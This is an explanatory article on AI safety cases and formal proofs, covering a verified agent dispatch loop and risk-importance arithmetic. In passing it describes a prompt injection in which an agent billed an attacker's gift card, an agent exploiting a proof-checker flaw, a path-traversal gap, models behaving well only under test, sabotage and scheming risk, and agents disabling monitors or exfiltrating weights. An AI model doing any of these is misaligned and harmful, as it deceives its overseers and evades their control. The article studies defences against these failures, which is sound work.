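# Whether unproven claims dominate the risk in AI safety cases

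## Safety cases and what a formal proof adds to them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Usually the people who build or run the system write it, and a regulator or other outside reader decides whether to accept it. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways for decades, and since about 2024 AI developers have begun to write something similar for their most capable models. Some claims in a safety case can be proved mathematically, while others rest on tests, experience or judgement. Researchers disagree about how much the proofs are worth when the other claims remain unproved.

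Safety cases began in Britain, where the nuclear industry adopted them in 1965 in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment. The regulator was meant to set the goal and leave the operator, who knows the plant better, to show how it meets that goal. Fixed rules tend to fall behind when technology changes quickly. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases, but they concede that the method can become mere paperwork, as the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 showed. They also concede that industries have adopted it more because it looks sensible than because anyone has shown that it works.

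### A small example

A safety case contains claims, which can be true or false, and evidence, such as test results, inspection records and proofs. It also needs arguments, which explain why a piece of evidence, or a group of smaller claims, is enough to establish a larger claim. Writers often leave out the arguments. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to an AI safety case that presents evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the two.

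Suppose a company wants an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own, to maintain its software. The agent reads bug reports, edits code and runs commands inside a sandbox, a part of the computer walled off from the rest. A member of staff must approve each change before it reaches customers. The top claim might be that over the next six months the agent has less than a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a threshold that Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, use as an illustration. Nobody can establish a claim that large in one go, so the company splits it by danger:

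1. No catastrophe comes from the agent breaking out of its sandbox.
2. No catastrophe comes from someone who misuses the agent.
3. No catastrophe comes from the agent's words persuading people to do harm.
4. No catastrophe comes from a mistake by the staff who run the agent and approve its changes.

Each of these is the top claim of a branch, the part of a safety case that deals with one danger. The whole case holds only if every branch holds. Under the sandbox branch, the company would put smaller claims about the isolation software and the hardware, and under those the evidence, such as a proof, a test log, or a report from hackers hired to try to break out of the sandbox.

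The list of four is itself a claim, since a fifth danger would invalidate the case even if all four branches were sound. *Formalism in Safety Cases* (Rushby, 2010) shows this by writing the top of a safety case in formal logic and checking it with a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from stated axioms. The example had three hazards. Formal verification dealt with one, and engineers analysed the other two with fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it. The prover confirmed that the conclusion followed and listed every judgement the conclusion depended on. One of these was that there were exactly three hazards, an axiom that a human reviewer had to approve.

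The most influential template for AI safety cases comes from Clymer and colleagues. The developer first defines the whole deployment, including the models, the other software and the staff. It then breaks "won't cause a catastrophe" into concrete outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leaving the company's servers. Next it justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as that "companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service" (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model). It then divides the deployment into subsystems and argues that none of them is likely to cause any of these outcomes alone. Finally, it looks for outcomes that several subsystems could cause together.

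Clymer and colleagues describe four types of argument about a subsystem, using the example of protecting a diamond from a robber. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who cannot walk (inability), is in jail (control), or is committed to obeying the law (trustworthiness). If none of these applies, the owner can hire a security firm and take its manager's word that the diamond is safe (deference). For AI, deference would mean relying on the judgement of other, credible AI systems.

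### Branches and legs

A developer may have more than one separate argument, or leg, for the same claim. If one leg fails, another can still support the claim. In the example, the company could support the sandbox branch by arguing that the isolation software keeps the agent in. A second leg could be that a monitor would notice an escape and shut the agent down before any serious harm.

Clymer and colleagues give the rules for combining probabilities. For two branches A and B, both of which must hold:

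P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B)

For two legs A and B, one of which is enough:

P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A given not B)] × [1 − P(B)]

Suppose the company is 90% confident in each leg, and would remain 90% confident in one if the other failed. The branch then holds with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99%. But if the monitor runs on the same machine that the agent would have to break out of, an agent that had beaten the isolation software might well beat the monitor too. If the company is only 50% confident in the monitor in that event, the branch's probability drops to 95%. Adding branches also lowers the probability that the whole case holds, because every branch must hold: with four independent branches at 99% each, it is about 96%.

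### What a proof covers

A formal proof is a mathematical demonstration, usually checked by computer, that a model of a system satisfies a specification, which is an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. Suppose the agent may also buy computing time, and a small guard program handles its payment orders. If the agent orders a negative amount, the guard pays nothing. If it orders more than $100, the guard pays $100, and otherwise the guard pays the amount ordered. The specification is that for every order, the payment lies between $0 and $100. The proof shows that this is true in each of the three cases. Since they cover every possible order, the result holds even for orders that no tester would think of, whereas testing would confirm it only for the orders tried.

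Real programs have far too many cases to do this by hand. Programmers write their proofs in the language of a proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, and its proof checker accepts each step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Finding a proof can take years, but checking it is quick and mechanical, and the result does not depend on who or what found the proof.

Suppose the agent places a thousand orders of $100 each. The guard meets its specification every time, but the company loses $100,000 because the specification limits each payment and not the total. Or suppose the company's bank also accepts orders by email, and the agent has an email account. The agent can then empty the company's bank account even though the proof is correct. Anyone who took the proof to mean that the money was safe had assumed that all orders pass through the guard. That assumption belongs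 to the world model, the formal description of the system's surroundings that a proof relies on. Even the proof about the guard alone needs a minimal world model, because it assumes that the computer executes each instruction as its designers intended.

The more a specification concerns the world, the more the world model has to contain. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that without a world model, a proof can only relate a program's inputs to its outputs. Harm happens after the program has produced its output, so such a proof does not cover it.

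A proven claim is one that a formal proof establishes, given the proof's stated assumptions. A residual claim is one that the safety case needs but no proof establishes. Proofs could support all four branches of the company's case, though to different degrees.

| Danger | A claim that could carry a proof | A claim that stays residual |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the software boundary | The isolation software blocks every command that reaches outside the sandbox | The hardware behaves as the proof assumes, and staff have set up the sandbox correctly |
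| Misuse | Nobody without a valid key can instruct the agent | People with valid keys do not use the agent for serious harm |
| Persuasion | The agent's messages go only to listed recipients | Nothing in the messages talks a recipient into serious harm |
| Operator mistakes | No change goes live without a recorded approval | The person who approves a change understands it |

In the sandbox row, the claim that could be proved is nearly the same as the claim the branch needs. In the persuasion row, the two claims are very different, because a list of recipients is easier to specify than a harmful message. Dalrymple and colleagues, who favour proofs, use a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice as their example of a specification that is hard to write.

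In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues rated formal certification strong on the confidence it could give and on how well it would carry over to more powerful systems, but weak on practicality. They knew of no formal property that, if proved, would show an AI model to be fully trustworthy, and they thought the weakest point of any such argument would be "ensuring that its assumptions apply to the real world".

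### The dispute over proofs

Doubts that advanced AI can be proven safe predate the best-known proposals for doing so. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was unconvinced that "provably safe" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better, was feasible. Goertzel argued that a proof about a real machine would rest on current physics and could become irrelevant when physicists next revised their theories.

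Three years later, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro took the opposite position in *Provably safe systems* (2023), arguing that proof is the only route to AGI that people can be sure of controlling. Testing leaves flaws that a sufficiently clever hostile system will probably find, but no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. So people can let an untrusted AI write the software, provided that it also supplies a proof, which a simple and reliable machine then checks. They called for programs that carry their own proofs and for hardware that runs only those programs. They wanted people to write the specification, with help from AI.

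The programme extended well beyond software. In their bioterrorism example, neither DNA synthesis machines nor drones would operate without a proof of safety. They also held that proofs would end misuse, since no user can make a system do what it provably cannot do. That is true of any act the specification rules out, so the difficulty becomes writing a specification that rules out enough. Against armies of persuasive bots, they proposed a "proof of humanness", which would establish that a person is speaking. It would not show whether the speaker is misleading anyone, or limit what an AI that openly presents itself as an AI can talk people into.

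Dalrymple and sixteen colleagues, including Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, turned the idea into a broader family of proposals called Guaranteed Safe AI. A system in this family has three parts around the AI itself, which may be opaque. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the AI, or each of its outputs, against the specification and the world model, and issues a guarantee that others can audit.

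The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of violating the specification instead of a full proof, and it can allow for errors in the world model. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.0001 and n is 1,000, that probability is at least about 90%. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow one system to combine rigorous world models for sensors with looser ones for social phenomena.

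They argued against relying on tests alone, partly because OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release and users still got around its safeguards within a day. They added that an AI might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasted.

Critics replied that the dangerous claims are the ones left unproved. They argued that a proof settles whether code meets its written specification, while a catastrophe is more likely to come from a specification that misses the harm, a world model that is wrong about people, or an authorized user. Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered part of this by arguing that every strategy for safe AI depends on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least puts them in writing. This defends the method as honest about its assumptions, but how much of the risk it misses is a separate, quantitative question.

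### Who writes AI safety cases now

The UK's AI Security Institute began a research programme on safety cases in 2024, and its staff have since published templates and sketches. Developers began publishing their own safety cases in 2025. Google DeepMind published a case that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) found that the case depends heavily on tests of the model's behaviour.

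In October 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude models. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was low. According to METR, the report divided the risk into nine pathways, including hidden back doors in code and poisoned training data for future models. Anthropic called it a "risk report" because it was not arguing that it had reached any level of risk fixed in advance, which a full safety case would have to argue. Anthropic has continued the series, but METR (2026), after reviewing the section of the February 2026 report on automated research and development, did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low. The August 2026 report covers the models' capabilities and behaviour and the company's safeguards for each type of risk, according to *Anthropic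 Risk Report* by the newsletter writer thezvi (2026).

OpenAI also published guidelines for its own training runs, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 28 September 2026. The company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

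The developers' published cases thus rest on tests and safeguards and make little use of formal proof. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older tradition of safety engineering, think even the testing comes at the wrong time. AI developers tend to build the model first and then argue that it is safe because they could not find anything wrong with it. Aircraft makers also test their engines, but their argument that an aircraft is safe to fly starts from decisions engineers made while designing it.

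## A proven AI component and the assumptions it rests on

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove something about the software around an AI model, without trying to prove that the model itself is trustworthy. A language model only produces text, and an ordinary program called the agentic framework turns that text into actions, such as opening a file or calling another program. Moon and Varshney verified PocketFlow, a framework of about a hundred lines, and know of no earlier proof of this type for an agentic framework.

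### An AI that may ask for anything

In PocketFlow, a developer lays out an agent's work as a graph. Each node is a task, such as reading a document, and labelled arrows lead from one node to the next. When a node finishes, it produces an action, and the framework follows the arrow whose label matches it. The proof is about the code that does this, called the dispatch loop.

Moon and Varshney assume only that the AI can request four kinds of action, each in a fixed form, such as a request to read a file together with the file's path. In their proof, they replace the AI with an arbitrary choice. This works like the "havoc" instruction in program verifiers, which gives a variable an arbitrary value so that a proof about the code after it has to work for every value. The proof therefore covers a helpful model, a model following orders from a hacker's email, and a program that picks actions at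 random. It also holds equally well when the developer swaps in a more capable model.

The loop checks each request against a policy with three rules:

1. The agent may read only files inside its workspace folder.
2. It may call only tools on an approved list.
3. It may take only a limited number of steps.

Suppose the workspace is the folder /work. If the AI asks for /work/notes.txt, the loop opens the file and records its path. If the AI asks for /private/keys, the loop refuses, and the formal model treats the refusal as a step in which nothing happens.

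Like the proof about the payment guard, this one goes through every possible case. Moon and Varshney also use induction to show that the record never contains anything the policy forbids. The record starts empty, so it contains nothing forbidden at first. At each step, the loop adds either an event that the policy allows or nothing, so the record still contains nothing forbidden.

### Linking a simple model to the code

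The proof relates two state machines, each a set of possible states with rules for where to start and how to move from one state to another. The abstract machine, M, tracks little more than which files the agent has read, which tools it has called and how many steps it has taken, so it is simple enough for a person to check by reading it. The program machine, I, follows the dispatch loop in more detail. The proof shows that every step of I matches a step that M could take, a relationship called refinement. Moon and Varshney follow the style of *IronFleet* (2015), in which Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues combined refinement with Hoare logic, a way of reasoning about code by stating what must be true before and after each part runs.

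Π_M(f) means that M's policy allows event f, and Π_I(e) means that I's policy allows event e. R(s, m) means that state s of I matches state m of M, and Q(e, f) means that event e matches event f. In slightly simplified notation, the theorem has two premises.

The abstract machine is safe: for every sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, every event f that M produces satisfies Π_M(f).

The program machine refines the abstract machine, which requires three things:

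- Start: every starting state of I matches a starting state of M.
- Step: if R(s, m), and action a takes I from s to s′ and produces event e, then the same action can take M from m to some m′ and produce an event f, with R(s′, m′) and Q(e, f).
- Policy: if Q(e, f) and Π_M(f), then Π_I(e).

The conclusion is that for every sequence of actions, every event e that I produces satisfies Π_I(e). If ⊨ means "satisfies, whatever the AI does", the whole theorem is:

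(M ⊨ Π_M) and (I refines M) ⟹ (I ⊨ Π_I)

It holds because M can copy any run of I, one step at a time, from a matching starting state. M's policy allows every event in the copy, so by the policy condition every event in the original run is allowed too.

I is still a mathematical description and not the running agent, so the corollary about the deployed system needs another assumption. Moon and Varshney call it effect exclusivity, which means that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified loop. Under this assumption, every external effect x that the agent causes is an event of I, and Π_I(x) holds. The agent in the payment example that could empty the company's bank account by email violates this assumption.

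### What the proof took to produce

AI models wrote most of the formal material. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specification, the state machines and the proof, working from a fixed template of safety properties. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, checked the proof, and its compiler translated the verified loop into Python.

An AI that can see a program while writing its specification may simply describe what the program does, and the program will then meet the specification trivially. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney built an "information barrier" that gave the step that wrote the safety property the interface and the template but not the code. They tested the method on two agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents before it answers. They processed each agent with and without the barrier, for four runs in total.

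Dafny accepted every proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent's graph. A run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Runs without the barrier used 25–56% more tokens because the AI also had to read the code.

Proving a small loop correct therefore now takes little effort. But PocketFlow is close to the smallest possible case, and Moon and Varshney leave larger frameworks, with dozens of kinds of action, to future work.

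Guards of this general type stop harmful actions in tests. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that sits between a model and its tools and checks each call against a policy written in Lean. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the guard and none with it, and their success at the tasks did not change significantly. In one example, an unguarded agent followed an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a tool's output, and billed a price difference to the attacker's gift card.

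### A specification that required nothing

Before each final proof, Moon and Varshney's software ran three checks on what the AI had written:

1. The files had to parse and pass type checking within thirty seconds.
2. A version of the proof with its substance stripped out had to fail. If it passed, the specification was demanding nothing.
3. A version with a plausible error, which an AI had planted in the proof, also had to fail. If it passed, the specification could not tell a good proof from a faulty one.

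The document-retrieving agent passed all three checks with a safety property that placed no limit on it. The agent was supposed to read only documents on an approved list. The template had no field for documents, though it did have one for tool calls and one for approved tools. With the barrier in place, the AI made do with these and treated each document as a tool call. The names were misleading, but the resulting property was the right one. Without the barrier, the AI could see from the code that reading a document was not a tool call, so it left the list of tool calls empty. The specification still contained this requirement:

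for every j from 0 to length(tool_calls) − 1: tool_calls[j] is in allowed_tools

An empty list has no entries to check, so the requirement is vacuously true whatever documents the agent reads. Dafny verified it, and the three checks missed the problem because they tested a different part of the proof.

This failure occurred with one of two agents, in a run that Moon and Varshney included for comparison, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. They designed the barrier to prevent specifications that copy the code, and they don't claim that it prevents vacuous ones. For those, they propose also checking that each list in the specification can contain at least one item.

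People make the same mistake without AI. In *IronSpec* (2024), Goldweber, Yu and colleagues give the example of a program that should sort a list of numbers. A beginner might specify only that the output must be in ascending order, but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy this specification. They found ten specification bugs across six real verified systems. They also describe a smart contract (a program that handles money on a blockchain) that was verified against a partly vacuous specification. In 2022, when the contract was already in use, its developer, Notional Finance, found that it allowed the same funds to be spent twice.

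A verifier checks a program only against the specification it is given, so it does not detect a missing requirement. *Spec-Harness* (2026) shows this with a function that swaps the case of a letter. The verifier accepted an AI-written specification that ignored most inputs, as well as the specification "true", which every program meets.

### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to be true of the real system. For the PocketFlow proof, it has five parts:

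1. The policy, Π_I, which has to forbid the events that would cause harm.
2. The matching between the two machines, R and Q. If it is wrong, the events in the proof may not be the ones that people had in mind.
3. Effect exclusivity. The agent must have no other route to the network, the file system or other programs.
4. The code that delivers the AI's requests to the loop. It includes the parser, which turns the model's text into an action. If the parser misreads a request, the loop still checks the action that results. But if the parser ran part of the text as code, the agent could bypass the loop.
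5. The Dafny verifier and compiler.

The proof also leaves out timing, hardware faults, what happens when several processes run at once, and flaws in the operating system. In April 2026, for example, the Xint Code research team disclosed a flaw that gave administrator rights on every major Linux distribution.

The policy needs the most careful reading. Its first rule, as stated in the published proof, is that the path of every file the agent reads starts with the path of the workspace. The path /work/../private/keys starts with /work, but most operating systems would resolve it to /private/keys, because ".." means "go up one folder". The rule therefore protects the keys only if other code simplifies the path before the loop checks it. The second rule limits which tools the agent may call but not what it passes to them. If an email tool is allowed, the agent can send any message to anyone.

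Moon and Varshney conclude that a deployed system could fail in three ways:

- The refinement proof does not go through.
- An external effect bypasses the loop.
- The policy leaves out something that matters.

Dafny reports a failed proof to the developer before anyone uses the system, but it cannot detect a bypass or an omission, so people have to look for those.

The best evidence on where verified software fails comes from *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* by Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), who spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems, including IronFleet, and found 16. Eleven were in or around the shim, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools, and two of these could have led the tools to accept an incorrect program. The other two were in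 specifications. They found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered, although mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs.

Fonseca and colleagues also changed seven lines of IronFleet so that a server no longer filtered out repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and had never meant their specification to cover it.

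The study covered a small sample of three research prototypes and did not look for bugs in the operating system or the hardware, but its results bear on both sides of the dispute. The proofs removed a type of bug that is common elsewhere, and every bug the study found came through something the proofs had assumed. The faulty interface code was short, typically a few hundred lines, so it was easier to search than the whole system. The testing tool that Fonseca and colleagues built for these parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

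Developers can also make an assumption safer by design. *Proof of Execution* (2026) proposes giving passwords and keys only to the component that carries out actions. An AI without the bank key, for example, cannot bypass that component to make a payment. The paper includes each remaining assumption about the deployment as a separate term in its error bound, which shows what each one contributes, but someone still has to estimate these terms.

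### What a guard at the boundary can enforce

Moon and Varshney call a property "boundary-enforceable" if it depends only on the action the agent requests, the details of that action, and what has happened so far. "No payment exceeds $100" is boundary-enforceable. So is "total payments never exceed $1,000", because the guard can keep a running total. The second rule would have prevented the $100,000 loss in the payment example.

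Basin et al. (2012) summarise an older finding by the computer scientist Fred Schneider that a monitor which watches a program and stops it before a violation can enforce only safety properties, which are roughly rules that something bad never happens. Such a monitor cannot enforce "the agent eventually answers every bug report", because at no point has the agent definitely broken that rule.

Harm can also come from a series of actions that each look harmless. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an instruction hidden in an email or web page can lead an agent through such a series. For example, an agent might read a confidential file and then send an email. The PocketFlow policy checks each file and each tool separately, so it would allow both actions if the file was in the workspace and the email tool was on the list. A policy that tracks what the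 agent has read could forbid the email. *Tether* (2026) gives a method for proving in Lean that a policy keeps secret data away from an agent over a run of any length. The test policy had 24 rules and many lists of exceptions, and *Tether* warns that writing realistic policies is tedious and error-prone.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem does not cover truthfulness, deception or manipulation. Moon and Varshney exclude them by design, because a guard would have to interpret the AI's output to judge them. If the developer added a classifier, a program that labels messages as harmful or harmless, a proof could establish that no message labeled "harmful" gets out. The claim that the classifier labels every harmful message correctly would remain unproven.

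In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) consider policies that rely on a fallible detector, such as one that looks for personal data. They compute an upper limit on the probability that the agent breaks the policy. The limit holds even if the detector's mistakes are correlated, but it depends on knowing how often the detector is wrong, which is hard to establish for a detector of manipulation.

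The theorem's value also depends on how narrow the interface is. If the approved tools include a shell, a program that runs any command it receives, the agent could delete the company's files or copy them to another country with a single call. The theorem would still be true, since the agent had called only tools on the list, but it would no longer rule out anything that matters. A stricter policy could inspect each command, but a command can download and run new code, so its text does not determine what it will do. Moon and Varshney accept this point. Once the interface includes a shell, safety depends on the sandbox around the shell.

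Many agents have such an interface. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents, the simplest of which passes its model's commands straight to the operating system. *Agents of Chaos* reports that developers increasingly give agents direct access to shells, file systems and browsers. The company's maintenance agent, which edits code and runs commands, would be hard to limit to four kinds of action.

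Moon and Varshney argue that several of the most serious dangers from advanced AI, such as theft of a model's weights or tampering with the systems that monitor it, consist of actions at a boundary. If so, a guard could in principle block them, but the PocketFlow proof has no rules about weight theft or tampering with monitors. The table sorts harms by whether the theorem covers them.

| Harm | Does the theorem cover it? | Reason or condition |
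|---|---|---|
| The loop calls a tool that is not on the approved list | Yes | Dafny has checked the proof |
| The loop continues past its step limit | Yes | Dafny has checked the proof |
| The deployed agent reads a secret file outside its workspace | Under assumptions | Every file access goes through the loop, and other code simplifies paths first |
| The agent sends a model's weights to an outside computer | Under assumptions | The policy lists the allowed destinations, and the agent has no other network access |
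| The agent switches off a monitor | Under assumptions | The policy forbids it, and no approved tool can do it indirectly |
| The agent does harm through a series of allowed actions | Under assumptions | The policy keeps track of earlier actions and forbids the series |
| The agent does harm through a shell | No | Calling the shell is an allowed action, whatever the command does |
| The agent's messages deceive or manipulate someone | No | The policy does not interpret meaning |
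| An authorised user directs the agent to do harm with allowed actions | No | The loop checks the action and not its purpose |
| An attacker exploits a flaw in the operating system or the hardware | No | The proof does not model them |

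## What it means for unproven claims to dominate the risk

The statement that unproven claims dominate the risk can mean at least three things:

1. Most of the risk that remains after the proofs comes through residual claims.
2. Most of the original risk came through routes that no proof could have closed.
3. Most of the doubt about the safety case concerns residual claims.

The company with the maintenance agent could find that a proof had removed nine-tenths of its original risk and that residual claims accounted for nearly all of the risk that was left. Evidence about the remaining risk therefore shows little about the make-up of the original risk, which limits what proofs can achieve.

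### Why the remaining risk is almost always residual

Laitonen and Niemelä, in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, work through a simple model of a pump line. The line fails if the pump fails (probability 1 in 100), the valve fails (1 in 10,000) or the pipe fails (1 in 100,000). The total is about 1 in 100, and the pipe contributes about 0.1% of it. Adding a second pump and valve in parallel means the line fails only if the pipe fails or both pump-and-valve pairs fail, which lowers its failure probability to about 1 in 47,000. The pipe's share of the risk rises to 47%, although the pipe itself is unchanged.

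A part's share of the risk can make it look worse after it improves. When Laitonen and Niemelä made the second pump ten times more reliable, the pump moved from a medium-risk category to a high-risk one under one choice of cut-offs. They recommend absolute measures, which change only for the parts that a modification affects.

If a proof removes all the risk it can reach, the claims it does not cover account for all the remaining risk, whether the proof removed 1% of the original risk or 99%. Every bug Fonseca and colleagues found came through an assumption, which is consistent with either case. Only their comparison with unverified systems is evidence of how much the proofs helped.

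Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, come to a related conclusion from logic. A program is safe if no input ever makes it break its specification, however long it runs. Tests cannot establish this, because there are always more inputs to try, but a proof can. Even then, the proof guarantees that the deployed system is safe only if four things are true:

- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
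- The mathematical theory behind the proof is consistent, so it never proves both a statement and its opposite.
- The definitions in the specification capture what people mean by safety.
- The model in the proof matches the deployed system.

Kang and Kim write that the risk "moves" to these four places. This describes where the remaining risk lies, but not how much of it there is, and the four conditions are not equally likely to fail. Consistency is a modest requirement, and it is enough to prevent a theory from proving an unsafe program safe. If a program is unsafe, some input makes it break its specification after finitely many steps. The theory can prove the result of any finite calculation like this one, so it would also prove the program unsafe, and it would be inconsistent.

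Faults in proof checkers are a more practical worry. In 2026 Lean's developers fixed four flaws that AI testing had helped to find. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to produce two "proofs" of a false statement. Users can reduce this risk by running a second, independent checker. They have no similar remedy for a mismatch between the model used in the proof and the deployed system, and an attacker can probe the deployed system for mismatches.

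Suppose a sandbox had a 10% chance of failing before the proof, and there is a 0.5% chance that at least one of the four unproven conditions fails. The proof has then cut the risk twentyfold, and all of the remaining risk comes from those conditions.

### The limit on what a proof can achieve

Let R be the total risk before the proof, and f the fraction of it that a proof could reach. The reachable part is f × R, and the rest is (1 − f) × R. The best possible proof removes the whole reachable part, so the risk reduction factor (total risk before a safeguard divided by total risk after it) is at most

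R / [(1 − f) × R] = 1 / (1 − f)

Proofs must apply to at least 50% of the risk to halve it, 90% to cut it tenfold, and 99% to cut it a hundredfold. If the company's agent has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, proofs alone can get that chance below 0.1% only if they apply to more than 90% of the risk. Computer scientists know the same formula as Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up.

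Nuclear engineers use both quantities. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined "risk reduction worth" for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as a way to decide which improvements to a plant would reduce its risk the most. It is the current risk divided by the risk if one feature worked perfectly. Fussell-Vesely importance, which the reliability engineer Fussell described in 1975, is the fraction of the risk that comes through combinations of failures that include a given component. Laitonen and Niemelä give the relation between them:

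risk reduction worth = 1 / (1 − Fussell-Vesely importance)

So f is the Fussell-Vesely importance of everything the proof could guarantee, taken as a group, and 1/(1 − f) is the group's risk reduction worth.

The nuclear definition also settles which risks count towards f. Engineers break an accident down into cut sets, which PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance* defines as sets of basic events that together cause the accident. A cut set is minimal if removing any one event leaves a set that is no longer a cut set. If a proof rules out one event in a minimal cut set, the remaining events can't cause the accident by themselves. Suppose the agent could do harm by writing to a supplier's engineer and persuading them to disable an alarm. No proof can establish that the engineer would refuse, but a proof that the agent's messages reach only listed recipients rules out the whole path if the engineer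 is not on the list. So f includes every path with at least one step that a proof can rule out, which may be more than a list of provable dangers suggests.

A company may still need a safeguard whose f is small. To show which features a plant most needs to maintain, Vesely and colleagues defined a companion measure, "risk achievement worth", which is the risk if a feature has failed divided by the current risk. In the original pump line, the pipe contributes only 0.1% of the risk, but the risk would be about 99 times higher if the pipe were certain to fail. A sandbox that already works well might have similar figures, in which case improving it would reduce the risk only slightly but removing it could be disastrous.

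These measures need care even in the industry that developed them. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* warns that the literature does not always define them consistently. The NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, an advisory letter from 2000, describes engineers sorting components by importance and then deciding how strictly to treat each group, without calculating how much the stricter treatment changes the risk. A safety case that ranks its claims by importance could omit the same calculation.

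### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose the total risk is 100 units and f is 0.40, so a proof can reach 40 units. The proof removes 95% of those, or 38 units, and leaves 2 because one of its assumptions may be false. It does not affect the other 60 units, so 62 remain. The risk reduction factor is 100/62, or about 1.61. The residual share, the fraction of the remaining risk that comes through residual claims, is 60/62, or about 97%.

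| Fraction of the risk a proof can reach (f) | Risk left, out of 100 | Risk reduction factor | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.25 | 1.05 | 99.7% |
| 0.40 | 62 | 1.61 | 97% |
| 0.90 | 14.5 | 6.9 | 69% |

Residual claims account for most of the remaining risk in every row, even the one where the proof has cut the risk almost sevenfold. The table understates their share because it leaves out the 5% that comes through the proof's own assumptions, which are part of the trusted base and also unproven. Including those assumptions would bring the share to 100% in all three rows.

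Improving the proof helps much more when f, the share of the risk that proofs can reach, is large. A perfect proof would raise the risk-reduction factor from 1.61 to 1.67 if f is 0.40, and from 6.9 to 10 if f is 0.90. If f is 0.05, even a perfect proof would reduce the total risk by only 5%.

The value of f also depends on what the company has already done. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agent starts with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, 8 percentage points through the sandbox and 2 through other channels. Then f is 0.8, and a perfect proof would cut the risk by a factor of five. But if the company first tests the isolation software and removes 90% of the sandbox risk, the total risk falls to 2.8 points, of which the proof could remove only 0.8. Now f is about 0.29, and the same proof would cut the risk by a factor of only 1.4. The two safeguards together still cut the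 risk by a factor of five, but how much the proof contributes depends on which came first.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, calls these two starting points inherent risk and residual risk. Inherent risk is the potential for harm before evaluators credit any of the system's controls, and residual risk is what remains after they credit the controls supported by evidence. Evaluators must record an upper bound on residual risk or state that they cannot estimate it, and they may not leave it at zero without comment. Anyone comparing proofs with testing has to state whether they start from inherent or residual risk.

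*R-BED* also separates three ways in which a system can lead to harm, which helps in estimating f:

- The system fails to meet one of its claims. A proof of that claim acts directly on this risk.
- The system meets every claim and still causes harm. The expected loss is the probability of this harm times its average severity. No failure appears in the formula, so a proof that the system works as claimed does not reduce it.
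- Someone misuses the system. The expected loss is the probability of an attempt, times the probability that it succeeds against the controls, times the average severity. A proof can lower the middle term, for instance by showing that nobody without a key can instruct the agent.

Developers have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate f. Transport accident records give measured shares of this type, but they cover other machines.

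### Risk and doubt can lie in different places

A company may be fairly sure about a large risk and very unsure about a small one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the company puts the chance of a catastrophic escape at 0.05%, based on long experience with similar isolation software. Its best guess for catastrophe through persuasion is 0.01%, but it sees a 1% chance that it has badly misjudged how persuasive the agent is, in which case the risk is 1%. The expected risk from persuasion is then about 0.02%, which brings the expected total to about 0.07%, under the company's limit of 0.1%.

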